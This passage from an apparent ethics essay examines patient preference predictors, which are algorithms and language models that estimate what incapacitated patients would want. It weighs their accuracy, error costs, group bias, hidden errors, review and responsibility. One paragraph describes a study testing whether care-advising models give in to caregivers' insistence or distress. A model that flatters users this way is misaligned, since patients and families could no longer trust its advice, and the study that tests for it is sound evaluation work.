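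These answers probably explain much of the gap. In the couples whom Meier and colleagues studied, 27.3% of respondents were wrong about resuscitation. If roughly the same share of partners were wrong here and 58% were right, the remaining 15% or so didn't know. Partners who did give an answer would then have been right about $58/(58 + 27.3) = 68\%$ of the time, the same as in the 2006 review and less than three points behind the best model. The samples only partly overlap, so this is a rough reconstruction. If it is right, most of the algorithm's advantage comes from always answering. That is useful to a hospital that has to choose whether to resuscitate, but a partner who admits she doesn't know has not misled anyone.

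Predicting the most common answer for everyone is also a strong baseline. Among the couples, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811 participants, always predicting "yes" would have been right about 63% of the time, more often than the partners and perhaps as often as the demographic model. The best model would then have beaten this baseline by about seven percentage points, avoiding about a fifth of its errors ($7.3/36.7$).

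Earp and colleagues find this result encouraging for the P4 and expect data specific to the individual to increase accuracy further, "possibly by a significant margin". According to Code & Cure, however, demographic facts such as age and sex were stronger predictors than people's values or medical history. Questionnaire ratings capture little of someone's values, and years of email may reveal much more. Still, the one test so far gives little reason to assume that a more personal predictor will be much more accurate.

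There is also some doubt about what the models learned. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences to Be Resuscitated*, also used a national survey of older Swiss adults and found that people who overestimated survival after resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model that predicts their answers correctly may partly be predicting who is misinformed.

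### Language models and the 85% figure

Researchers have so far tested language models mostly on fictional patients. Nolan, Balch and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, invented 50 incapacitated patients and described each one's values in five ways, through rankings, questionnaires and short narratives. The models identified the treatment at issue in 44 of the 50 cases and recommended what to do. Three experts gave the recommendations 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's recorded values. Because the patients were fictional, the experts could judge the recommendations only against written descriptions, not against a real patient's choice.

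*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, a conference abstract, reports a test that at least has definite right answers. The researchers showed GPT-4 one, three or five of a patient's choices between donor kidneys, which differed in how long they would work and how long the patient would have to wait, and asked it to predict another choice by the same patient. But the 605 patients were again synthetic. The researchers generated them from a statistical model of how real patients had answered, so their preferences vary only in ways that the model allows, and real patients' preferences are probably less orderly.

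*Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), a conference abstract on cancer care, reports that language models can predict patients' preferences better than caregivers can. It puts caregivers' typical accuracy at 50%, about the same as guessing. A model could beat 50% and still be well below the 68% in the main review.

The Stanford and Google DeepMind simulations scored 85%, and Earp and colleagues write that if a P4 could reach "something like 85% accuracy", it would be much better than most human surrogates. But the simulations' score is relative to how often the participants repeated their own answers, so it is not directly comparable with the 68% accuracy rate. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long American questionnaire on matters such as government spending, race relations and the existence of God.

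If participants repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a simulation with a score of 85% would have matched $0.85 \times 0.80 = 68\%$ of their answers. That equals the surrogates' figure, but the two tests are too different for this to mean much. Scored the same way, relatives who were right 68% of the time would also get $0.68/0.80 = 85\%$ if patients repeated 80% of their treatment choices. Earp and colleagues describe the ratio correctly, but then compare it with surrogates' uncorrected scores.

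None of the survey questions was about choosing a treatment for oneself. Earp and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that the ability would transfer to medicine once researchers have done the necessary work. Marchegiani, following Sharadin, objects that producing text like the patient's and predicting her medical choices are different tasks, and that success at one does not generally justify confidence in the other. Both sides agree that only tests on actual treatment preferences can show how far the ability extends.

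### Why the kind of error matters

Even a reliable accuracy figure would not show which mistakes the algorithm makes. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients would want resuscitation and 30 would refuse it. A hospital that resuscitates everyone is right 70% of the time and never withholds treatment a patient wanted, but it resuscitates all 30 patients who would refuse. A model that makes 15 mistakes in each direction is also right 70% of the time, but 15 people die without the attempt they wanted.

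Whether that is worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the table, an overtreatment error counts as one unit of harm and an undertreatment error counts as either two or four.

| Rule for 100 patients | Accuracy | Undertreatment errors | Overtreatment errors | Harm at 2:1 | Harm at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resuscitate everyone | 70% | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Follow a model that errs equally both ways | 70% | 15 | 15 | 45 | 75 |
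| Follow a better model that errs equally both ways | 80% | 10 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

If one error is four times as bad as the other, even the model that is right 80% of the time does more harm than a rule that ignores the patient. If it is twice as bad, the model and the rule do equal harm. The problem comes more from acting on whichever answer is more likely, which treats the two errors as equally bad, than from the models themselves.

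A hospital can do better if it uses the probability and takes the costs into account. Let $p$ be the probability that the patient would refuse, $U$ the cost of an undertreatment error and $O$ the cost of an overtreatment error. Stopping treatment is a mistake only if she wanted it, so its expected cost is $(1 - p)U$. Continuing is a mistake only if she would refuse, so its expected cost is $pO$. Stopping has the lower expected cost when

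$$pO > (1 - p)U, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{U}{U + O}.$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. At a ratio of 2:1 it rises to 67%, and at 4:1 to 80%.

Mrs K, the invented patient on a ventilator, has an estimated 72% chance of refusing it. Whether the hospital should stop the ventilator also depends on how much worse it is to let her die against her wishes than to keep her alive against them. If it is twice as bad (2:1), the hospital should stop, because stopping has an expected harm of $0.28 \times 2 = 0.56$, compared with 0.72 for continuing. If it is four times as bad (4:1), the hospital should continue, because the expected harm of stopping rises to 1.12. The answer changes at a ratio of $0.72/0.28$, or about 2.6, so people who accept the same prediction can still disagree about the ventilator if one puts the ratio at two and another at three.

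Improving the algorithm's accuracy cannot settle how heavily to weigh undertreatment against overtreatment. Undertreatment is usually irreversible, which is a strong reason to give it much more weight, but months on a machine may be exactly what a patient most dreaded. Ideally the weights would reflect how strongly she felt. The survey Rid and Wendler designed would include questions about strength of preference and could supply some evidence about this, but somebody would still have to choose the threshold.

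The formula also requires the model's probabilities to match how often patients would refuse. Suppose the model gives a group of patients a 72% chance of refusal, but only 60% of them would refuse. The true figure is below both thresholds, so at 2:1 the hospital would turn off ventilators it should have left on. Two models can be equally accurate while only one has this fault, because accuracy measures only whether each prediction falls on the correct side of 50%.

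### Errors that fall on particular groups

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 people who had acted as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but recurring worries were that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care and that it would be biased against minority groups.

An average can easily hide such a bias. If a predictor is right 72.2% of the time for nine-tenths of patients but only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, for the remaining tenth, it is still right about 70% of the time overall ($0.1 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 72.2 \approx 70$). Even equal accuracy across groups would not guarantee fairness, since the errors could be mostly undertreatment in one group and mostly overtreatment in another.

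A predictor's accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups, because a nationally representative survey contains few members of each minority. Of the 667 respondents in *I Wish I Knew*, only 13 spoke Italian. If a predictor were right about half of a random sample of 13 people, its true accuracy for the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. To measure it more precisely, researchers would have to recruit far more people from small groups than a representative survey would include.

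Relatives may do worse for some groups too. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites research on African-American dialysis patients in which patients and surrogates agreed on the goals of end-of-life care only 35% of the time, and 60% of surrogates were unsure how the patient would feel about continuing life-sustaining treatment. The 35% measures agreement on goals, so comparing it with the 68% for yes-or-no treatment choices does not show how much worse relatives do for this group. The findings are still a reason to compare algorithms with relatives within each group. An algorithm that does badly for a minority might still do better than its members' relatives, and good average performance does not guarantee an improvement for every group.

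Adding ethnicity or religion to the model would improve predictions for only some members of a group. Suppose 80% of people in a religious community want life support to continue, and the model learns this and little else about them. It will predict "continue" for everyone in the community, and be wrong about every member who doesn't want that. Demographic models are disproportionately wrong about people whose wishes differ from those of others like them, because the models base their predictions on what those others want. A son might know that his mother's wishes differ from her community's.

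### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

A flaw in a widely used predictor causes the same kind of error for many patients across the hospitals that use it, whereas a relative's misjudgment affects only one patient.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 similar patients, 600 would want a treatment and 400 would refuse it. A model has wrongly learned that such patients usually refuse, so it predicts refusal for all of them. If hospitals follow it, 600 people go without treatment they wanted. If relatives decide instead and are right 68% of the time whatever the patient wanted, they make about 320 mistakes, of which 192 are undertreatment errors and 128 are overtreatment errors. The model might still match relatives' overall accuracy by doing better with other kinds of patients. The total number of mistakes would then be the same, but many of the model's would be undertreatment errors concentrated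 in one group of similar patients.

An algorithm's errors seem worse when they fall mainly on one kind of patient. It is unfair for those patients to bear so much of the risk, and a second opinion loses its value if the next hospital consults the same model. With relatives, a mistake in one family at least gives no reason to expect the same mistake in the next.

Relatives' mistakes are also partly systematic. If many relatives project their own wishes onto patients or lean towards aggressive treatment, they share a bias. That bias would be much harder to remove than an algorithm's, since most people act as surrogates only once or twice, and training one family does nothing for the others. Developers who discovered that their model misread these 1,000 patients could correct it everywhere at once. Whether repeating an error makes an algorithm more dangerous than relatives therefore depends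 largely on whether anyone would discover the error.

### How much better an algorithm would have to be

According to the 2024 proposal for the P4, the system "would only have to be somewhat more accurate" than surrogates to be useful. Several commentators thought this standard too low. Ballantyne and Style objected that it ignores the data security, regulation and staff training that a P4 would require, and the time that people would spend creating their digital twins. At the other extreme, Rzepinski and colleagues wanted to be sure that a decision would match the patient's preferences, not merely that the system had a good statistical record.

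Earp and colleagues reject the demand for certainty, which seems right, because no surrogate could meet it and sometimes even the patient couldn't. On costs, they answer that companies are developing simulations of individuals for other purposes, so much of the technology will exist anyway, and that each use would be cheap once a system was running. They accept that it is not obvious how accurate a system must be, and would welcome a formal cost-benefit analysis.

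They also argue that a P4 might be worth having even if it were only as accurate as surrogates. It could answer faster, draw on the patient's messages from recent weeks, make the decision less distressing for relatives, and help patients who have no relatives. Because so many people lose capacity, even a small improvement in accuracy could benefit many patients.

The last argument holds only if the gain in accuracy does not come with worse kinds of error. Suppose relatives are right about 68% of 1,000 patients and a model about 72%, so that relatives make 320 mistakes and the model 280. If relatives lean towards treatment, they might make 80 undertreatment and 240 overtreatment errors, while the model makes 140 of each. If undertreatment is four times as harmful as overtreatment, the relatives' mistakes add up to $80 \times 4 + 240 = 560$ units of harm and the model's to $140 \times 4 + 140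 = 700$, so the model would do more harm despite being more accurate. "Somewhat more accurate" is therefore too vague as a standard unless proponents also specify how they would weigh the two kinds of error.

The accuracy a predictor needs also depends on its role. Biller-Andorno and colleagues set a stricter standard for a predictor that resolves disputes, and a calculation supports this. Suppose that a surrogate is right 68% of the time and a predictor 70%, and that their errors are independent. They will agree in $0.68 \times 0.70 + 0.32 \times 0.30 = 57\%$ of cases, and when they agree they will be right 83% of the time. A daughter who hears that the predictor agrees with her has good reason to feel more confident, so a predictor no better than relatives can still be useful as an adviser.

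When the predictor and the daughter disagree, the predictor will be right only 52% of the time, which hardly justifies overruling her. To be right in four out of five disagreements, it would need an overall accuracy of nearly 90%, and no predictor has come close to that on treatment decisions. Even a predictor that only advises is probably less useful than these figures suggest, because some patients are hard for anyone to read. A woman who hid her doubts about her church from her family may also have kept them out of her emails, in which case her daughter and the algorithm would agree and both be wrong.

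*Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) argues instead that hospitals have not adopted predictors because designers aim at a few general preferences and ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. On this view, greater accuracy alone would not lead hospitals to use them. The review's example is neurological intensive care, where families of patients with acute brain injuries face decisions under time pressure. A model that predicts very well whether a healthy 60-year-old would want resuscitation may be of little use to these families.

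## How a wrong prediction would be noticed and corrected

Developers could fix a flaw in a predictor everywhere at once, but only if somebody noticed it. With most medical software, somebody eventually notices an error, as when a program wrongly finds cancer on a scan and the biopsy comes back clear. There is no comparable test for whether a program correctly predicted what a patient would have wanted.

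### Why mistakes stay hidden

Suppose the hospital stops Mrs K's ventilator because of its predictor, although she would have wanted to stay on it. No one present could tell her death from that of a woman who would have refused the ventilator. She left no record of her wishes, could not answer when the doctors needed to know, and can no longer be asked. If the hospital had continued and she had recovered, someone could have asked her, but after a month on a ventilator she might give a different answer from the one she would have given before.

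Earp and colleagues grant all four points, and add that illness may change some survivors so much that they are arguably no longer the same people. They reply that relatives are in the same position. If Mrs K's son decides, nobody can check his guess either. They think the difficulty comes from incapacity itself, so no tool, person or decision standard can remove it. They therefore consider it reasonable to compare the available methods as well as possible.

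Relatives' errors are as hard to confirm as a predictor's, which is a good reply to anyone who would reject predictors for that reason and leave the decision to relatives. But relatives have other claims to decide, since the patient may have chosen them or would at least have expected them to be there. A predictor has little in its favor besides accuracy, so doubts about whether anyone can measure that accuracy weaken the case for predictors more than the case for relatives.

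Predictors are easier to test, though. Developers can run one on thousands of test cases before clinicians use it, then change one detail and run it again, which nobody can do with a human surrogate.

### What a hospital would learn from survivors

A hypothetical hospital obtains 1,000 predictions over several years and follows every one. It withholds treatment from 400 patients, all of whom die. It treats the other 600, and 120 of them recover enough to answer questions. The hospital asks these 120 whether they would have wanted the treatment, and 108 say yes. It concludes that its predictor is 90% accurate.

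In reality the predictor is right only 70% of the time. It has made 300 mistakes:

| The predictor's advice | Patients | Patients who can answer later | Actual errors | Errors the hospital finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 400 | 0 | 160 (undertreatment) | 0 |
| Treat | 600 | 120 | 140 (overtreatment) | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 | 300 | 12 |

The hospital can check only 12% of the predictions, and these include none of the 160 undertreatment errors, because those patients all died. From the interviews alone, the true accuracy could be anything from 10.8%, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, to 98.8%, if all of them were right. Following 10,000 patients would not narrow this range, since 88% of the predictions would still be unchecked. A software update could raise the number of undertreatment errors from 160 to 260, and the hospital would still report 90% accuracy.

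The hospital would learn much more by running the predictor while relatives and doctors decided without seeing its output. Some patients predicted to refuse treatment would then receive it and survive. If doctors had treated all 400 and a fifth had recovered, as among the 600, the hospital could have asked the 80 survivors whether they wanted the treatment. If those survivors were typical, about 32 would have said yes.

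*Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (Belanger, 2025) reports that Ahmad plans to test his models on data that Harborview Medical Center in Seattle already holds, and that he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Since the models played no part in these patients' care, the survivors should include some whom the models would have expected to refuse treatment. Patients whose families or doctors decided against treatment would still be missing.

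Real follow-up can reach more than 12% of patients, but it has similar gaps. Kiphuth, Köhrmann and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective agreement and consent to neurocritical care is influenced by functional outcome*, traced 704 patients from a German neurological intensive care unit. A year later 292 had died, and only 294 (42%) answered for themselves. Relatives answered for the rest. The researchers asked whether the patient would agree to the emergency treatment again, given the outcome. The answer was yes for 94% of patients without disability, 76% of those with mild to moderate disability and 19% of those with severe disability.

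All these patients had received intensive care. If a predictor had advised it for all of them, interviews a year later would have made the predictor look excellent for patients who recovered well and terrible for those who did not, although nobody knew at the time how well each would recover. The 19% also largely reflects the opinions of relatives, who gave 102 of the 161 answers for severely disabled patients. A hospital that monitored its predictor through satisfaction surveys would not have noticed a problem, because over 90% of respondents were satisfied with the hospital stay, with no significant difference between outcomes, even though only 51% would have agreed to the treatment again.

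### Better tests than waiting for survivors

Predictors are usually tested on hypothetical scenarios. This has a great advantage, because every participant is alive to answer and the test can reveal undertreatment errors as easily as overtreatment errors. But a predictor's score depends on the questions. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted choices more accurately when the options differed more obviously, so a test full of easy choices would overstate any predictor's accuracy.

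The larger doubt is whether hypothetical answers are the right thing to predict. R. Sean Morrison, a palliative care doctor, told Belanger that decisions about hypothetical scenarios "do not correlate" with decisions people make in real time, and that better prediction cannot fix this. If he is right, the finding that relatives are wrong about a third of the time is also in doubt, because it too comes from hypothetical scenarios. Nobody would then know how accurate relatives or algorithms are, or which are more accurate.

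Earp and colleagues suggest adding a test on people close to losing capacity, such as a woman about to have a major heart operation. Developers would make their prediction using only data from before a fixed date. Shortly before the operation, a researcher would ask her what she would want if she did not wake up properly. If she lost capacity and regained it, the researcher would ask her again.

Asking patients before a foreseeable incapacity and again after they recover has two advantages over the other methods. If a patient dies, her first answer is still on record, so developers can detect an undertreatment error. If she recovers, comparing her two answers shows how much the illness changed her views. If one in ten patients changes her mind, developers know roughly how far to trust interviews with survivors who were never asked beforehand. But the method works only when someone can foresee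 the incapacity. It would include few patients like S, the 26-year-old whose cardiac arrest left her in a vegetative state, and people with planned operations or slow illnesses may differ from those who have sudden emergencies.

Interviews after recovery reach people who went through the real emergency, including those nobody expected to fall ill, and who know what the treatment is like. But Emily Moin, an intensive care doctor in Pennsylvania, told Belanger that this knowledge leads some patients to report different preferences after life-saving treatment, so their answers do not accurately represent what they would have said before. She calls the data available for training such models "convenient ground truths". Interviews are probably more useful for finding considerations that a predictor left out than for calculating its accuracy.

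### Learning from past decisions

Hospitals have far more records of what relatives and doctors decided than of what patients wanted, so developers may be tempted to train a predictor on those decisions.

The model would copy past mistakes in the records, and the harm would depend on the kind of mistake. If 80 of 100 similar patients would refuse a treatment and 20 would want it, a model that cannot tell them apart will predict whichever decision is more common in the records.

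| How relatives decided in the past | Refusals in the records | The model predicts | Agreement with the records | Agreement with the patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 68% of the time, whatever the patient wanted | 61 | Refusal | 61% | 80% |
| Right for 95% of patients who wanted treatment and 50% of those who would refuse | 41 | Acceptance | 59% | 20% |

In the first row the relatives' mistakes are scattered and largely cancel out, so the model is right more often than the people it learned from. In the second row the relatives lean towards treatment, often choosing it for patients who would refuse, and the model chooses it for all such patients. A developer who tested either model against further records would find an accuracy of about 60%, and could not tell from this that the first model is useful and the second is wrong for four patients in five.

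Hospital orders may also be a poor guide to what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a multicentre study in which patients' expressed preferences for end-of-life care agreed with the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. A model could score 100% against those orders and still match the patients' preferences less than a third of the time.

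Ahmad describes a problem that is harder to correct. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order. Mistrust of hospitals, poor communication and real differences in what people want may all contribute, and a model trained on the orders cannot separate these causes. Forcing it to recommend DNR orders equally often for every group could override real differences in preference. Ahmad proposes that each DNR note state who started the discussion, in what language, and whether an interpreter or relatives were present. Developers could then at least exclude from the training data the orders least likely to reflect the patient's own wishes.

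Once hospitals follow a predictor, its predictions enter the records as treatment decisions. If developers train the next version on those records, it will learn the old version's mistakes, and tests against the records will count those mistakes as correct predictions.

### Catching a mistake before it does harm

An undertreatment error usually cannot be found after the patient has died, so the best time to look for one is before then. One way is to continue treatment for a fixed period while looking for more evidence.

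Mrs K's case shows when that would be worthwhile. At a 72% chance that she would refuse, and with undertreatment counted as twice as bad as overtreatment, stopping her ventilator has an expected harm of 0.56. Suppose one more week of unwanted ventilation counts as 0.1, a tenth of the harm of continuing it indefinitely. Waiting then adds $0.72 \times 0.1 = 0.072$. Let $q$ be the chance that something turns up during the week that settles what she wanted, such as a letter, or a lucid hour in which she can answer. If nothing does, the hospital stops as before. The expected harm of waiting is

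$$0.072 + (1 - q) \times 0.56,$$

which is lower than 0.56 when $q$ is above $0.072/0.56$, or about 13%. If the week is painful enough to count as 0.3, the chance has to be above 39%.

A week's delay can also close off options. After a severe stroke, a patient may begin to breathe without the ventilator but remain badly disabled, and stopping the ventilator is then no longer an option. Kiphuth and colleagues observe that starting intensive care by default can delay a decision to limit it until severe complications occur. The hospital therefore needs to set a date to reconsider and list what it hopes to learn by then. The timelines in *A case for preference-sensitive decision timelines to aid shared decision-making* (Göcking, Gloeckler and colleagues, 2023) could help, since they are meant to identify the points during intensive care when the right decision depends on the patient's preferences.

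Resuscitation leaves no time to review a prediction. Moin told Belanger that when her team does not know what a patient wants, it errs on the side of attempting resuscitation until it can reach a surrogate or judges that the effort is no longer appropriate. A hospital could follow the same rule when the only evidence against resuscitation is an unreviewed prediction.

Relatives are the most likely to spot a mistake. Ahmad imagines a pregnant woman on a ventilator after an accident, whose outdated records include a refusal of ventilation. An algorithm relying on those records could wrongly predict that she would still refuse, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. Her partner might know that the pregnancy had changed her mind, but he can object only if someone tells him that a prediction was made and what went into it. Moin argues that doctors who make a DNR decision on their own must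 inform the patient or surrogate and give them "the lowest of barriers" to disagreeing. That seems a sensible minimum for predictions as well.

If the predictor is a language model, a relative might also argue with it directly. That is useful only if the model changes its answer in response to new facts about the patient, and not because her daughter insists or cries. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) describes a way to test this in models that advise on care. The researchers keep the patient's case fixed and vary what the caregiver asks for and how. In some versions the caregiver claims to know the patient best, and in others expresses fear or guilt. They also include versions in which the caregiver asks for the correct option, to distinguish a model that agrees with a good request from one that agrees with any request. Developers could test a preference predictor the same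 way.

### Review, reporting and withdrawal

Ahmad proposes that contested outputs should automatically go to ethics review. How much work this makes depends on how often relatives disagree with the predictor. If relatives are right 68% of the time, a predictor is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, 1,000 cases would divide as follows:

- in 476, both are right;
- in 204, the relative is right and the predictor is wrong;
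- in 224, the predictor is right and the relative is wrong;
- in 96, both are wrong, and nobody objects.

If every relative who disagreed with a prediction said so, the committee would have 428 cases to review. Review could correct at most 204 of the predictor's 300 mistakes. It is uncertain whether relatives would object this often in practice. A hospital could reduce the number of reviews by making them automatic only when following the prediction would mean withholding or stopping treatment. Mistakes in those cases are also the least likely to be discovered later.

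The committee does not know what the patient wanted either, but it can find other mistakes. For example, the prognosis may have improved since someone entered it, or half of the emails in the training data may have come from a husband who shared the account. The committee needs to see the evidence behind the prediction to find them. As Marchegiani points out, people usually can't tell from a personalised predictor's output whether it reflects the patient's own writing or a plausible guess from general training data.

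Ahmad also wants an auditable record of how people accepted, modified or rejected each output. For a language model, this should include the software version and the exact prompt, because small changes in wording can alter the answer. If developers later discover a flaw, the hospital can use these records to find affected patients who are still alive, some of whom may have a DNR order based on the faulty prediction. It can also run the corrected version on old cases to see which decisions would have been different, a check that has no equivalent for relatives' decisions.

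Ahmad is less convincing on routine audits. He wants hospitals to monitor how often the predictor wrongly recommends a DNR order in each group of patients, but they cannot calculate that figure without knowing what the patients who died had wanted. They can see how often it recommends DNR orders for each group and whether this changes over time. Ahmad suggests keeping the gap between groups below 5%, but he acknowledges that a larger gap may reflect real differences in preferences. A sudden change would be a good reason to investigate, but the predictor could be working badly even if the figures were steady.

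Some flaws would become visible only if hospitals pooled their reports. Suppose a model predicts that 1,000 similar patients would refuse treatment, when 600 of them would want it, and these patients are spread evenly over 40 hospitals. Each hospital has 25 of them and undertreats 15. If relatives object in one in five of those 15 cases, staff at each hospital see three unhappy families over a year or two and probably attribute the objections to grief. Someone reading the reports from all 40 hospitals would see 120 objections about the same kind of patient.

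A reporting system needs a rule for when objections lead to action. Hospitals and developers could agree in advance how many similar objections would suspend the predictor for the kind of patient involved, and who would have the power to suspend it. Without such a rule, each objection would look like one family's word against a tool with good average accuracy. It would also be wise to start small, because no predictor is in clinical use yet and there are no past incidents to learn from. Earp and colleagues suggest starting small for a different reason, to find out whether families feel pressure to defer to the predictor.

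### Asking the patient in advance

The patient is best placed to correct a prediction, before she loses capacity. In *Beyond presumed autonomy*, Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, both intensive care doctors, propose a living will that people prepare with the help of a personalised predictor. While they can still decide, they would formally consent to its use and then confirm that the resulting document fits their values. The proposal is a response to Annoni's objection that a prediction about an incapacitated patient is not something she decided. With such a living will, the patient would have decided at least the answers she had seen.

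The approach could also suit *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project at the National University of Singapore's medical school. Its developers intend the system to learn what matters to a person by working through structured scenarios with her, so she would be present to correct it.

A patient's approval of a prediction is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 15 people aged 40 and over tried an AI agent meant to act as their proxy. For each of five scenarios, such as incurable cancer or a long decline in a nursing home, they decided whether they would want resuscitation before seeing the agent's recommendation and reasons. They said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those it had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen. Its recommendation matched their prior choice in only 56 cases (75%).

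When the agent contradicted participants, they sided with it in 9 of 19 cases. The researchers suggest that its detailed reasoning may have helped participants reflect. That may be true, but participants may also have deferred to a fluent explanation. Either way, a hospital that asked only for approval would have recorded as correct nine predictions that differed from what the person had said minutes earlier. The sample was tiny and most participants were well educated, so the proportion may differ elsewhere.

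The person should give her own answer before seeing the algorithm's prediction, as in the researchers' study. The living will should record both, and where they differ, someone should ask her on another day which one she stands by. Developers could also occasionally include a recommendation they know is wrong, and explain afterwards, to test whether reviewers are checking.

Reviewing some predictions does not verify the rest. If a woman has approved the predictor's answers about cancer and dementia, it still has to extrapolate to a severe burn. She could test how well it does this by answering some scenarios that the developers keep out of the training data. But if the predictor gets eight out of ten right, its true accuracy for her could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. People also change their minds. Nine of the 15 participants revised at least one of their stated preferences during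 a single session, usually after a scenario raised something new. Ahmad recommends dated updates for this reason, so that relatives can at least see how old an approval is.

With these safeguards, the result looks much like a carefully made advance directive. Funer and Hempeler would welcome that, since they fear that enthusiasm for prediction will distract people from using digital tools to help patients state their own wishes. But the safeguards protect only those who take part, and most people have never made a directive. Everyone else would benefit indirectly, because developers would learn from the corrections where the predictor tends to fail. The corrections may be less useful for them, though, if people who plan for incapacity want different things from people who avoid the subject.

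## Whether anyone would be responsible for the decision

Some wrong predictions will get past every check, and occasionally a family will find out. In a variant of Mrs K's case, the predictor has replaced her son as her surrogate, and the hospital stops her ventilator on the 72% estimate despite his objection. A month after the funeral, he finds a letter she wrote to her sister, asking for every day that a breathing machine could give her. He wants to know who is responsible for her death, and critics of such systems fear that nobody would be.

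### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general, long before anyone proposed a personalised predictor. Applied to Mrs K, it runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and could have known the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over, or foresight of, a particular output of a model that learned its behaviour from data.
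3. So when a harm follows from such an output, nobody is responsible for it.

Matthias illustrates the first premise with a candle. If a man burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it. Similarly, when a manufacturer specifies in an operating manual how a machine will behave, it transfers control of the machine, and therefore responsibility, to the operator.

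Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. A programmer who wrote every line of a program can trace a fault to one of them. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules, so its makers can find out what it will do only by trying it. Matthias imagines a lift that has learned its building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. He thinks it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer, which could not have predicted this.

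How well this fits a preference predictor depends on the design. Matthias's lift keeps learning while people use it, and much of his argument depends on that. A population-based predictor is a fitted statistical model, and its developers can calculate beforehand what it will output for any set of answers. A language model fine-tuned once on Mrs K's emails stays the same afterwards, but nobody can tell from its weights why it outputs 72%. The second premise is most plausible for the system that Ahmad described to Belanger as ideal, which patients would keep correcting throughout their lives.

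The argument is also missing a premise, that nobody was in a position to decide whether to act on the output. A doctor who opens a stranger's letter cannot foresee its contents, but she is responsible for what she does after reading it. Likewise, someone at the hospital knew about the 72% before anyone touched the ventilator. The premise is true only if the hospital had made the prediction binding, which would itself have been someone's decision.

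Matthias answers the suggestion that a human should check each output with the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images. The program is meant for places without a senior pathologist, and he points out that nobody would need it if an expert were available to verify every diagnosis. Similarly, the hospital would not need a predictor if the doctor could tell what Mrs K would have wanted. The doctor can check whether someone entered the right prognosis, but she cannot check the predictor's answer. She has some control over the outcome, though perhaps not enough to carry all the responsibility for it.

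### Four kinds of gap in Mrs K's case

"Responsible" has several meanings, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the debate has often run them together. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI may weaken:

- culpability, which means deserving blame for wrongdoing, given what a person intended, knew or controlled;
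- moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people;
- public accountability, the duty of public bodies to justify their conduct to a forum that can question and judge them;
- active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals in the first place.

Matthias's argument is about culpability. In Mrs K's case, four parties might be to blame, and each of them controlled something.

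| Party | What they controlled | When blame would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training data, the tests and the warnings to users | They knew that the model misread patients like her and kept quiet |
| Hospital | Whether to use the predictor, for whom, and with what authority | It made predictions binding without good evidence that they were reliable |
| Clinician | The details entered and what the family heard | She entered an outdated prognosis |
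| Son | What he told staff about his mother | He knew about the letter and hid it |

In the remaining case, everyone did these things properly and the estimate was accurate for the group, but Mrs K was among the 28% who would have wanted to stay on the ventilator. Then perhaps nobody is culpable for the error, and Matthias has found a real gap in responsibility.

Matthias's argument is narrower than his conclusion suggests. A developer whose model is wrong about three patients in ten can foresee some 300 errors in 1,000 cases, even if she can't say which patients they will affect. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against individual errors and so doesn't answer the question of responsibility. But people do answer for risks they knowingly impose on strangers. A brewery that sells beer knowing that one bottle in a thousand will burst can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know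 which one. Whether the hospital is to blame therefore depends on whether it was reasonable to adopt a policy that would foreseeably end some patients' lives against their wishes, and the people who adopted the policy can be asked about that.

Moral accountability can fail even if the prediction was correct and nobody is to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot explain to a patient how an AI system arrived at a diagnosis. Mrs K's doctor can tell the son that the estimate was 72%, but if he asks why it was not 40%, she may be unable to answer. The developer may not know either, or may refuse to explain because the model is a trade secret.

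A public hospital also owes an explanation to people outside the family. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how digital systems moved discretion in public agencies from officials who met citizens to programmers and data analysts, often in private companies. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of contractors who could not or would not explain failures in systems that some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. A son who complained to the hospital's board might learn that the doctor followed hospital policy and that the policy followed the vendor's recommendations, but the vendor's engineers would not be there to explain them. If the son made the decision himself, he would owe no public explanation, because he would be acting as a private person.

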